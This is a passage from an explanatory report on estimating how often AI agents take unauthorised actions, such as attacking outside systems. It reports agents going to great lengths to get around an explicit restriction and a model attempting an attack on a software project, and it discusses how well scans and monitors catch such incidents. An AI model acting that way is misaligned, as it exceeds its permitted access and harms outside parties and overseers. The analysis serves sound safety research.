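Anthropic has come closest to counting these incidents. It scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Claude found the four known incidents and no others as severe, a rate of about one per 2.3 million transcripts reviewed. This rate is a poor estimate of how often an agent attacks when it has the chance, because all four incidents came from one partner's misconfigured tests. If those tests accounted for 2,000 of the transcripts, the rate in that setting would be 1 in 500.

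Finding all four known incidents is a useful but small check on the scan. A method that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The check is weaker still if Anthropic designed the scan knowing what those four looked like.

#### Developers and outside reviewers

The developers and their outside reviewers mostly agree on the facts but emphasise different causes. OpenAI's account of the July tests notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The institute accepts this as a possible contributing cause. Willison goes further and says the institute itself accidentally attacked other companies. On this reading, an office that writes clear rules should expect a much lower rate of unauthorised actions.

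The Hugging Face incident is evidence against relying on written rules to prevent unauthorised actions. OpenAI's instructions clearly limited agents to one specified method, and hundreds of agents went to great lengths to get around the restriction. But this rule covered how to solve the task, not which outside systems the agents could access, so the incident does not show that a direct prohibition would fail. The office should still write the rules, since this takes almost no effort, but it has no measurement of how much they would reduce unauthorised actions to use in its plan.

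Outside reviewers have so far had little opportunity to estimate a rate. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and answered seven agreed questions, but their scope did not include whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. They could not run the main model. They had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and they warn that it made errors and may have given too charitable a picture. Their counts of agents and messages are probably accurate to within a few per cent, because they traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them. Their account of why the agents acted as they did is less certain.

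In late July, just before its work at OpenAI began, METR listed what a fuller investigation would need. The Decoder reports that the list includes complete transcripts, the ability to run the models involved, and permission to search training data for how often similar incidents occurred. That search would give reviewers the number of both incidents and runs, though the runs would come from training rather than customers' work.

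On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes, and on 23 October it published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the software project. The changes make AISI's tests safer, but later rates will not be directly comparable with July's 8.2% because the agents no longer have the same freedom.

Companies that monitor their agents in ordinary use could provide a better figure. OpenAI says it is deploying such monitoring broadly. If it published the number of tasks it monitored, the number it flagged and the share of planted violations its monitors caught, a planner could calculate a rate for real use. For example, if 50 cases were confirmed in 10 million tasks and the monitors caught half of all violations, the rate would be 1 in 100,000.
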